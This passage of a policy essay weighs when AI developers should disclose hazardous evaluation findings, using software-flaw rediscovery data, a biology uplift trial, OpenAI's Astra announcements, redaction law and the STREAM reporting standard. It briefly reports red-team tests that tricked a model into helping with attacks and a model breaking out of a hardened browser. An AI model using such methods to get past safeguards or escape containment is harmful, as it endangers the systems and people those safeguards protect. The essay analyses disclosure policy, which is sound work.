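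If the person who finds the weakness is an attacker, both sides of the formula change. Let *a* be his chance of success with the information, *b* his chance without it, and *r* the chance that he finds it unaided. His chance of success is *a* with publication and *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* without it, so publication raises his chance by (1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*). With *r* at 26%, publication adds 26% less danger than it would if he could never have found the weakness alone. B also grows, because an unaided attacker would strike people whom nobody had warned.

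There are measurements of this for software, because governments that keep flaws secret for spying want to know how long the secret will last. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a rediscovery when two independent parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. (OpenSSL was much lower, but only 57 of the flaws came from it.)

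Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report from the same year, reached a lower figure. They studied a private collection of *zero-day* flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk of independent discovery was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days, although 40% of the flaws became public over the lifetime of the collection.

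Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in data and method. The flaws they studied came from popular products with many people hunting for bugs, and someone had chosen to report each one. Ablon and Bogart's came from a group that kept them for its own use and may well find or prefer flaws that others overlook. Jason Healey of Columbia University also objected in The Intercept (2017) that the RAND figure counts only flaws that became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about those that other states and criminals find and keep secret. The higher figure has the same limitation because it depends on reports to the software's makers. Both rates may therefore understate how often others find the same flaws.

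If rediscoveries are spread evenly over a year, RAND's rate gives a 3% chance of rediscovery in six months and Android's gives about 12%, so the example's 5% a month is pessimistic by 2017 standards. But an even spread is doubtful, because more than 60% of rediscoveries for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, though this may be partly because the count stops once a flaw is public.

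AI is a reason to expect higher rates of rediscovery now. Herr and colleagues point out that separate parties often find the same flaw with the same tool, and that malicious groups are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available. An AI model that can search code for flaws is such a tool. Two people who use the same model to search the same program will probably find some of the same flaws, and so may two people who use it to look for holes in another model's safeguards.

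### Hazards that expire, and some that grow

Keeping a finding secret becomes less useful over time as others rediscover it, and fixing the flaw can make the information harmless. But hazards can also grow, so Lewis and colleagues advise estimating future as well as present danger. For example, a public genome sequence becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper to build organisms from scratch.

The lag between the most advanced AI models and *open* models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough estimate of how long a dangerous capability stays exclusive to one developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, put this lag at about four months in May 2026. If only one developer's model now gives novices real help in the laboratory, that developer can expect others to catch up within months, whatever it publishes. It therefore has a reason to reconsider its silence after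 four months, much as people who find software flaws set deadlines for disclosing them. Defenders have a reason to want the warning at once, since they have the same four months to prepare.

The average lag before open models catch up is less useful for deciding when a particular finding has become safe to publish, because it can't be used to predict when they will acquire a specific laboratory skill. The technique from the invented study might also work on an open model, where no company can install a better filter or close an attacker's account. The technique could then be more dangerous after four months than before. The bare conclusion, by contrast, becomes less sensitive once open models have the same ability and people know it, because there is little left to conceal.

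### How uncertain uplift estimates are

This weighing requires some idea of how much a model helps. The best public evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

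The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence either way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that range covers anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 11.

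Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

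The models also date from mid-2025, so even a precise answer would now be out of date. The trial concerns how much a model helps someone who already has internet access. A developer deciding whether to publish its transcripts has to estimate separately how much they would help an attacker who may already have a model.

### Who has to prove the case

When the evidence cannot show even whether P₁ − P₀ is large or small, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. On this view, anyone who wants to publish must first show that publishing is safe.

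Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous*, consider when governments should share information that terrorists might use. Policymakers typically answer that sharing anything that could help terrorists is dangerous. Shapiro and Siegel call this answer incomplete, and in terms of the formula, it leaves out B. B is just as uncertain as the hazard, and if an attack would be catastrophic, failing to prevent it is as harmful as helping to cause it.

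A developer can also count the same worry twice. Suppose it is 90% sure that its technique adds nothing to the risk of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the technique adds one percentage point. That is 10 expected deaths, which the formula already includes. If the developer then demands extra proof of safety because the unlikely case would be terrible, it gives that case more weight than its own estimate supports. A defender of caution could answer that people are bad at imagining unlikely disasters and so estimate the risk too low. That is plausible, but people may be equally bad at imagining what a warning could have prevented.

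A better argument for caution is that publication is irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds a technique today can still release it next month. This favours waiting when waiting does little harm, for instance because a confidential warning has already reached everyone who could repair the weakness. If no such warning has gone out, waiting can also have irreversible effects, because people may be harmed in the meantime.

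It therefore seems reasonable to assign the burden of justification separately for each part of a finding. The technique and the transcripts have obvious misuses, so those who want them public should explain what defenders would gain that they could not get in confidence. A developer who wants to withhold the bare conclusion should have to give a specific reason to expect harm. Without one, Convergence Analysis would call it only a potential hazard. The developer also benefits from silence, and Swire predicts in the earlier draft that companies with monopoly power will hide more than is good for society. Any remaining doubt about releasing the conclusion should therefore count in favour of publishing it.

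## Which grounds for disclosure are met by conclusions without methods

In the hypothetical laboratory study, most of the hazard lies in the technique, the transcripts and the details of the failed safeguard. The developer could withhold all three without wronging anyone if the conclusion alone satisfied everyone entitled to disclosure. Whether the conclusion is enough depends on the ground of the duty, because what people need to know varies with why they are entitled to know it.

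The table shows, for each ground, what the recipient must be able to do with the information, which layers of the finding that requires, and whether the conclusion is enough without the methods. Some recipients must *act*, like a hospital preparing for an attack. Others must *decide*, like voters choosing how much risk to allow, or *check*, like a regulator looking for mistakes in a test. The size of the effect is counted as part of the conclusion, and several of the answers are open to dispute.

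| Ground | The recipient must | What this takes | Is the conclusion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Act | The bare conclusion and advice; for anyone who has to repair something, the failed safeguard or the technique | With advice, for most people; not for repairers |
| Respect for people exposed to the risk | Decide for themselves | The conclusion, with its size and uncertainty | Yes, if it includes the uncertainty |
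| Democratic self-government | Decide together | The same, plus the standard for calling a risk acceptable | Nearly |
| Dependence of the ignorant on the informed | Rely on the speaker | The conclusion and evidence about the speaker | Only from a speaker they have reason to trust |
| Accountability | Check the developer's conduct | The test design, the failed safeguard and at least some transcripts | No |
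| Correction by other scientists | Check the result | The test design, the technique and the transcripts | No |

### Preventing harm

On this ground, the developer owes people a warning because the warning could save them. It can do so only if somebody then behaves differently, and none of the six layers of the finding tells anyone what to do. A town that finds bacteria in its water tells residents to boil it. They don't need the laboratory's method, or even the bacterial count, but without the advice about boiling they would only be frightened. The developer's equivalent might be to tell suppliers which orders to query and hospitals which symptoms to report. (Such advice can be hazardous too, since a public list of suspicious orders is also a list of what to buy.)

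A conclusion alone is not enough for people who prevent harm by fixing AI systems. A rival developer with a similar filter cannot fix it after learning only that such filters sometimes fail. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give governments, other participating developers and independent experts much more than conclusions, including safety evaluation results with the underlying code and data, and a detailed explanation of safeguards. Another developer could use these to change its own practices, and national security experts could propose further tests or restrictions. These recipients are few, but they can often prevent more harm than everyone else combined.

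### Respect for people exposed to the risk

People whom a developer exposes to danger are entitled to take that danger into account when deciding how to live, even if knowing about it makes them no safer. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and some thought treatment was futile. But even when treatment is futile, a patient has decisions to make about the time left. Those doctors withheld a conclusion, the diagnosis, and their patients would hardly have felt more respected if they had received the biopsy slides along with it.

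Disclosing everything can even defeat the purpose of disclosure. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes consent forms too complicated for the patients who sign them to understand. The signature protects the hospital, but she thinks a simplified and honest account might earn the doctors more trust. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) adds that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. Most residents of a city would have the same difficulty with hundreds of pages of laboratory transcripts.

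An honest simplified account still has to include the uncertainty. If the laboratory study had only ten people in each group, a tripled success rate could mean that one person succeeded without the model and three succeeded with it. Even if the model made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of those four people in the model's group 29% of the time. With a thousand people in each group, chance would almost never produce a rise that large. A resident who hears only that the success rate tripled cannot tell how strong the evidence is, and disclosing the number of participants would not help an attacker.

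If respect requires consent, the fact that nobody asked the residents is a serious objection to the risk itself, but it gives them no extra claim to the methods. Unlike a patient offered an operation, they cannot refuse to live in a world that contains the model, and publishing the transcripts would not change that.

### Democratic self-government

Citizens of a democracy have a right to a say in the rules that govern developers, and they cannot use it well if only the developers know the facts. Most citizens also cannot judge technical research. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that this does not make policy undemocratic, because citizens can rely on what experts tell them if they can judge which experts to trust. On that view, citizens can vote responsibly without reading transcripts.

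But Anderson also says that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements in applied science, and that ordinary people may criticise a theory for the values it incorporates. The laboratory study contains several such judgements, including what counted as success and whether a rise of 20 percentage points amounts to "real help". If the developer announces only that uplift stayed below its threshold for concern, it has made the decision that belonged to the citizens. They need the threshold, stated in terms of consequences, and enough of the test design to see how the result relates to it.

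The table's answer is therefore "nearly". The missing piece is part of the method, but usually the least dangerous part. People told that "novices had to complete the task twice without help" can argue about whether the standard is too lax without learning how to complete the task. If even a general description would name a material or step that attackers had overlooked, citizens would have to leave that part of the judgement to representatives who can read the description in confidence.

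### The dependence of the ignorant on the informed

People who cannot investigate a danger have to rely on those who can, and this reliance is itself a reason to tell them about the danger. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such reliance can be rational, because a layman has good reasons to believe a claim if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman's reasons are evidence about the expert and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig gives his own belief in relativity physics as an example, since he may never be able to understand the evidence for it.

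If Hardwig is right, laypeople do not need the methods, and many of them could not use them. They do need good reasons to think the developer carried out a proper inquiry, and a bare conclusion gives them none. It would help them to know who ran the study, who paid for it, how many people took part, which outsiders have seen the results, and whether the developer's earlier claims proved correct. Almost all of this is harmless to publish. O'Neill's demand that people be able to assess what others tell them is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because laypeople have to assess the speaker's honesty, competence and reliability rather than the experiment.

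The philosopher Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic obligation to be transparent. Figdor reconstructs his argument in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023). On her reading, a layperson who learns from scientists relies on two premises. The first is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of what they assert is that it meets scientific standards. The second is that laypeople should accept whatever meets those standards. Transparency can undermine belief in the first premise, because many people have a false picture of how good science works and mistake ordinary practice for misconduct.

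Moore's main example is climate science. In 2009 someone published emails between climate scientists, including one about a "trick" used "to hide the decline". Moore says that closer inspection revealed little unusual, but the emails convinced some people that the science was corrupt. Laboratory transcripts could mislead in similar ways. Readers may overestimate how much the model's answers helped because they are fluent, or decide from a few comical failures that there is no danger.

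This is a good argument against assuming that more detail always improves understanding, even for findings that carry no hazard. But it depends on institutions deserving trust. Thousands of climate scientists compete to find one another's errors, whereas a developer testing its own unreleased product has no such competitors, so a sensible reader would doubt John's first premise. Moore adds that John's approach works only on people who already trust the experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position, and Figdor thinks openness is how institutions win back trust they can no longer take for granted. She points to the *New York Times*, which explains to readers why it is not identifying a source. A developer could similarly explain why it is leaving out a technique. Her evidence is mainly that good journalists behave this way, and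 she concedes that it may not persuade everyone.

### Accountability

A developer has to answer for how it handles the risks it creates, so other people must be able to find out whether it tested its model properly and acted on the results. If they receive only the developer's conclusion, they have to rely on its assessment of its own work.

Arguably, the public should look only at an evaluator's results. Moore describes an argument by the economist Andrea Prat about fund managers, some of whose clients look only at yearly returns while others ask them to explain their strategy. Prat argues that the second group gets worse results, because the managers start doing what the client finds appropriate instead of what they think will work. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, has a similar worry about experts who must justify themselves to people unable to recognise good reasoning. An evaluator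 who expects the public to read every transcript might choose tests that look impressive over more informative ones.

Returns are a poor model for catastrophes, though. Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.5% risk of disaster each year and a careless one runs 2%. After five years, the careful developer has a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the careless one still has a 90% chance, so comparing their records barely helps to tell them apart. Moore makes the same point about predictions of sea-level rise, where waiting to see whether the experts were right would defeat the purpose of asking them. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to account before a disaster has to examine how the developer works.

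Prat's and Nguyen's arguments are about supervisors who cannot judge what they see, so they count against publishing the methods to everyone but not against letting competent outsiders examine them. O'Neill similarly says that the evidence needed to hold someone to account may differ from the evidence the public needs to decide whom to trust.

### Correction by other scientists

Scientists can find each other's mistakes only if they can see how a result was reached. For example, the novices with the model might have had more laboratory experience than those without it, or the scorers might have known who was in which group. Anderson counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data "for no good reason" or withhold methods others need to repeat an experiment. A real hazard may be a good reason, so a developer that withholds its technique isn't necessarily evading scrutiny.

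But withholding methods, even for an excellent reason, can delay the discovery of a mistake, as well-meant secrecy did in the botulinum case. Other scientists who have only the conclusion can at most run their own study of the same question, if they have access to the model. If they find no uplift, nobody can tell whether the original developer made an error or knew a better technique.

### The objection from distrust

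A bare conclusion that seems sufficient may still not be enough when it comes from the developer, because the audience has reason to withhold trust. Under Anderson's tests for laypeople, a conflict of interest counts against a speaker's honesty, and the developer profits from the model it is describing. Keeping methods secret counts against a speaker's sense of responsibility, and the developer is doing that too. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether a developer is withholding methods because of a genuine hazard or because it has something to hide.

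Anderson's remedy is to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, which she thinks anyone with a high-school education and web access can do, though Hardwig thinks laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. Anderson demonstrates her method on global warming, where thousands of researchers have examined the evidence. When only one company has the model and the logs, outside experts can't examine the evidence, so no such consensus can form. Anderson advises people to suspend judgement when there is no consensus, but people who suspend judgement about a warning may well ignore it.

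People who receive a warning without the methods behind it would often be wrong to ignore it. Suppose a hospital could take its oldest machines offline for £10,000, and a successful attack on them would cost £1 million. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of a successful attack is above 1%. Suppose also that this chance is 5% if the developer's model is dangerous and practically zero otherwise. If the developer warns that its model is dangerous, and the hospital thinks the warning is as likely to be false as true, the chance of a successful attack is 2.5% and the hospital should take the machines offline. The same is true if the developer announces that its model is safe and the hospital gives that claim even odds.

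So people who half believe a warning can find it useful even without the methods behind it, at least when the precaution takes little money or effort, but a reassurance without methods is useless to them. Distrust weakens the other grounds for disclosure more. A resident who thinks the developer may be exaggerating the danger to advertise its model, or playing it down to avoid regulation, has not really learned what risk she faces, and voters who share her doubts have no agreed facts to argue from.

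### A checker in place of the public

The best reply is that members of the public do not have to check the finding themselves. Moore points out that people rarely judge experts alone. They rely on "trust proxies", such as elected representatives, newspapers or campaign groups, which have given the matter the attention that most people cannot. After the climate emails came out, there were eight investigations, one by a House of Commons committee. For the laboratory study, a proxy could read the transcripts in confidence and publish an *attestation*, an outside reader's statement on whether the withheld material supports the published claims.

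Hardwig allows for such a chain, in which the layman has good reasons to believe that a third person has good reasons to believe the expert, but he warns that it extends the layman's reliance on others rather than ending it. How much the chain helps depends on how readily the checker rejects false claims. Suppose a reader gives the developer's claim a 60% chance of being true, and the checker endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to 87%. If the checker also endorses 90% of false claims, the reader's confidence should stay at 60%. O'Neill jokes that managers want this kind of auditor, one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". The public therefore also needs evidence about the checker that it can assess, and widespread trust in the checker is not such evidence.

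If a good checker verifies the conclusions, they best meet the ground that the ignorant depend on the informed, since that ground requires only a chain of well-founded trust. They partly meet the grounds of respect and self-government. A checker can confirm that the success rate rose from 10% to 30%, but only the people concerned can decide whether to accept the danger, so the size, the uncertainty and the threshold still need to be public. A checker also makes a warning more believable, but doesn't help a rival developer with a broken filter, who needs to know what is wrong with the filter.

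The accountability ground is still met if the checker can act on what it finds or report to someone who can. A checker with no such power may inform the public, but O'Neill thinks accountability should also give institutions a reason to behave well. She warns against splitting these purposes into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". If a regulator received the full finding and the public received only a cheerful summary, the developer would be accountable to the regulator but would still be managing what everyone else thinks.

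Of the grounds for disclosure, scientific correction is the one that conclusions without methods meet least well. Suppose each person who reads the methods has a 10% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. Three checkers then have a 27% chance of catching it, and thirty readers have a 96% chance. Choosing better checkers helps, since three people with a 30% chance each would reach 66%, but nobody can choose them perfectly in advance. Moore gives the example of AIDS activists without scientific credentials who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials and may have improved the science. No list of suitable reviewers would have included them. Losing this kind of correction may be justified where the hazard is real, but it is a reason to state the finding with less confidence.

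### OpenAI's statements on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

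The warning came quickly, as OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion only the night before. But it contained no advice for outside defenders. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its testing partners, but the other measures it listed were for itself, such as stricter isolation and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A hospital could learn from the warning that something was coming, but not when it would come or what to do about it.

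The definition of the threshold was the most useful part for decision-makers, because anyone could use it to argue about whether a company should be building such a model. The finding was much vaguer, since "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance, and OpenAI gave no scores. OpenAI did not cite an information hazard as the reason, and the likelier explanation is that the tests were only days old. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

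OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation on 1 September and gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have been exposed to those problems before, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

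OpenAI named neither of these two products and described none of the flaws, which is appropriate for a public statement under the analysis of harm prevention. The software's maintainers are the ones who need the details, and OpenAI said it was disclosing the two V8 flaws to them. It did not say the same about the flaws in the hardened browser and operating system, where a private report would matter just as much.

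Other defenders could again take only general precautions. Three days later, ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, told technology organisations and security administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. That was sensible, and about as much as anyone could infer from the designation without further advice. Citizens and people exposed to the risk were better informed than in August, because "cannot rule out" had become a definite judgement with examples of what the model could do. They still did not know how often its attacks succeeded against well-defended systems, or at what cost.

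OpenAI also made a reassuring claim, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Its evidence included tests in which people try to trick the model into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse might be trivial or alarming, depending on what the requests were and how many of them the other layers of protection would have stopped. OpenAI left further detail to a document due at launch.

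A sceptical reader could therefore make more use of the designation than of the reassurance about safeguards. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both, since a model that breaks into hardened systems is also an impressive product. But a defender who only half believed the designation still had reason to take easy precautions, whereas the claim about safeguards gave that defender no reason to relax. In August OpenAI had promised that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. In September it mentioned that outsiders had also attacked the safeguards, but it did not publish their conclusions.

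## Redaction: what may be removed and what must remain

The developer in the invented laboratory study can publish its report without the parts that would help an attacker by *redacting* it, which means removing some passages and publishing the rest. A careful redaction has five steps:

1. Divide the document into parts small enough that harmless text does not disappear along with its dangerous neighbours.
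2. Remove only the hazardous parts.
3. Mark each gap where it occurs and show how much is missing.
4. State the reason for each removal.
5. Keep the original.

How much a redaction removes depends on how finely the developer divides the document. Suppose its ten-page chapter on the failed safeguard records when the developer noticed the failure, how many dangerous exchanges got past the filter, how long the fault had existed and what caused it. If the developer treats the chapter as one unit, it removes all ten pages. If it works paragraph by paragraph, it removes only the page on the cause, and readers still learn that the filter missed, say, 140 of 200 dangerous exchanges. Redacting individual words can backfire, because readers may be able to guess blacked-out nouns from the rest of the sentence.

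Marking redactions matters because a report with an unmarked omission looks complete. A reader who knows that two pages on a technique are missing can at least discount the claims that rest on them. If someone later suspects that the developer removed too much, checking will require the original.

### How US courts handle redaction

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, with nine exemptions for material such as classified information and trade secrets. It does not bind private companies such as AI developers. But agencies and requesters have litigated redactions under it for half a century, and the resulting rules address most of the ways a redaction can go wrong.

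When part of a document is exempt, an agency may delete that part but must release any "reasonably segregable" remainder. It must also show how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if technically feasible, unless marking the deletion would cause the harm the exemption is meant to prevent. Since 2016, an agency has also generally had to foresee actual harm from disclosure before withholding text, even if the text falls into an exempt category.

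Sometimes the harmless text is useless without the rest. In *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency may withhold harmless passages that are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones, but it wanted the agency to describe how much of the document is harmless and how that material is spread through it. The transcripts from the laboratory study are probably intertwined in this sense, because readers would learn nothing if the developer published only the novices' greetings and complaints. The test design is much easier to separate.

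The best-known rule comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for government reports on how federal agencies managed their staff, and the agency that held them refused with a general claim that they were exempt. The appeals court pointed out that Vaughn could not argue against claims about documents he had never read, and that the judge would have had to search them without his help. It therefore required an itemised list, now called a *Vaughn index*, that matches each withheld portion to an exemption and a justification. General labels do not satisfy this requirement. In *King v. Department of Justice* (1987), the same court rejected an FBI index that sorted the deletions into broad categories without describing what the particular passages contained.

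An entry for the laboratory study might read, "We removed two pages containing the wording of the instructions that drew better help from the model, because it would raise an untrained person's chance of success." Listing the published claims that depend on the missing passage (here, the 30% success rate) would also be useful, although US courts do not require it. Some entries will have to be vaguer. For example, if the developer explains that it removed the cause of the filter's failure because other companies' filters have the same fault, attackers will know to try those filters too.

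### STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations

A Vaughn index depends on there being a complete document from which an agency removed something. AI developers write their own reports, and a detail that was never included leaves no gap. Readers can recognise such an omission only if they know what a complete report would contain.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed what developers should disclose, and what they may leave out, when they report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller requirement. The table summarizes each group and lists the sensitive material that the criteria specifically allow a developer to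 leave out. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools and other methods testers use to try to get the best performance out of a model.

| Group | What the report should contain | What it may leave out as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attackers and capabilities the test concerns, the scores that would be worrying, a sample question and answer | Dangerous parts of the sample |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what did the grading | Parts of the grading instructions |
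| Elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards active, how testers drew out its abilities | Ways past the safeguards, other sensitive techniques |
| Performance | Scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions | Nothing specific |
| Baseline | Human scores for comparison, or the reason for having none | Nothing specific |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time allowed for review, disagreements | Sensitive details of disagreements |

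Only about half a dozen of the 28 criteria mention sensitive material, but McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold other information if they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest. Their examples of hazardous details are how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

A developer loses no points under the standard for leaving out a sensitive detail if it shares the detail with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report. METR, where two of the standard's authors work, has since reviewed Anthropic's redactions. A redacted version of a sample question is enough. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example that omits the pathogen's name and replaces the four steps of the protocol with a note of their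 approximate length, 600 words. Readers can still see that the question requires a complete laboratory procedure, with specific genetic targets and a way to verify success, and that it is about as difficult as the average question in the test.

The standard also lets developers omit proprietary methods. This protects a commercial interest, which, as argued above, does not justify keeping quiet about a danger. The attestation makes the omission less troubling, because a company that withholds its elicitation methods to protect trade secrets must still show them to someone who can judge whether the testing was thorough.

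Another specimen is harder to accept. It is a model answer explaining how a fictional company concluded that its AI posed a medium risk. The "important evidence" it lists includes twelve threat scenarios that the company tested but cannot describe because of information hazards. According to the answer, those tests confirmed that the higher risk level was not warranted. This kind of reassurance gives a sceptical reader the least, because the evidence behind it is withheld. The answer does mention six government experts who confirmed the risk level based on the results and the internal tests, and an outsider has little else to rely on for this part of the argument.

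STREAM's first version applies fully only to benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks on which a model gets a score. It offers provisional guidance for uplift studies like the invented one. Under that guidance, evaluators should describe the task design in as much detail as is feasible and advisable given the hazards, so the developer decides how much detail to give.

### What three model reports left out

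*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out in the spring of 2025, before the standard existed. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion independently, and then all three met to resolve disagreements, occasionally by a vote. Gemini's report had only one initial reader. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. If a report had omitted something because it was sensitive but supplied an attestation, it would have received credit.

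Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the o3 report satisfied 11 of 20 at least partly. No test in the Gemini report satisfied more than 5 of 19. Counting the best example of each criterion from any report, the three companies together at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23, eight of them fully.

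Reed and colleagues did not sort the missing details by how dangerous they were, but they single out three of the seven unmet criteria: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. It's hard to see how an attacker would use the third, but a real hazard could explain the absence of the first two. The Claude report, for instance, describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and gives no example. Reed and colleagues also mention other possible motives: companies may fear that their future models will train on a published question, or that rivals will copy their methods. OpenAI had published redacted sample questions from a biological study in 2024, so some disclosure was possible.

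Other omitted information was plainly harmless. The Gemini report gave no human scores for a virology test, but the other two reports did, so the scores can hardly have been dangerous. Readers of the Gemini report could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues compared its results with expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had faced a harder version of the virology test. The o3 and Claude reports left out confidence intervals for the virology test, which Google had published.

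So a fair amount of what was missing from the reports had nothing to do with information hazards, and nobody has shown that most of the rest did. Three reports are a small sample, and the researchers applied a standard they had helped write. They also chose companies already among the most open, and thought reports were getting more detailed over time. But a developer that leaves out harmless figures makes its claims of hazard harder to believe, because readers cannot tell which omissions had a good reason.

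### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts information must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as its reasons for redacting permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

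This covers the last three steps of the procedure, and the word "necessary" arguably covers the second. The statute allows redactions for trade secrets as well as public safety, so readers can tell a hazard from a commercial interest only by the description. If a developer writes only that it removed material "for trade secret and public safety reasons", readers can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. The statute doesn't require a Vaughn index, but a description of "the redaction" seems to call for more than one sentence covering every redaction in the report.

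A larger gap is that a developer need only publish summaries of its risk assessment results, and summaries necessarily leave things out. Suppose the developer of the laboratory study writes one paragraph stating that it tested for biological uplift, found some, and added safeguards. It has omitted the size of the effect and the test design, among other details, but it has not redacted the paragraph, so it arguably has no redaction to describe or justify. The separate ban on materially misleading statements may catch the worst cases. The redaction rule will have more force for the framework, because the developer must publish the document itself, not just a summary.

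New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same rule. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original allowed what the law firm Alston & Bird summarises as "appropriate redactions" to protect public safety, privacy and confidential information. It also required a developer to keep its safety protocols for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The amended text, in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's list of reasons for redaction, its duty to describe each redaction and its five-year retention period. If a model was in use for three years, the developer would have had to keep the unredacted protocols for at least eight years under the old rule, but only five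 under the new one. However, readers now have a right to be told why something is missing, which probably matters more to them than the longer retention.

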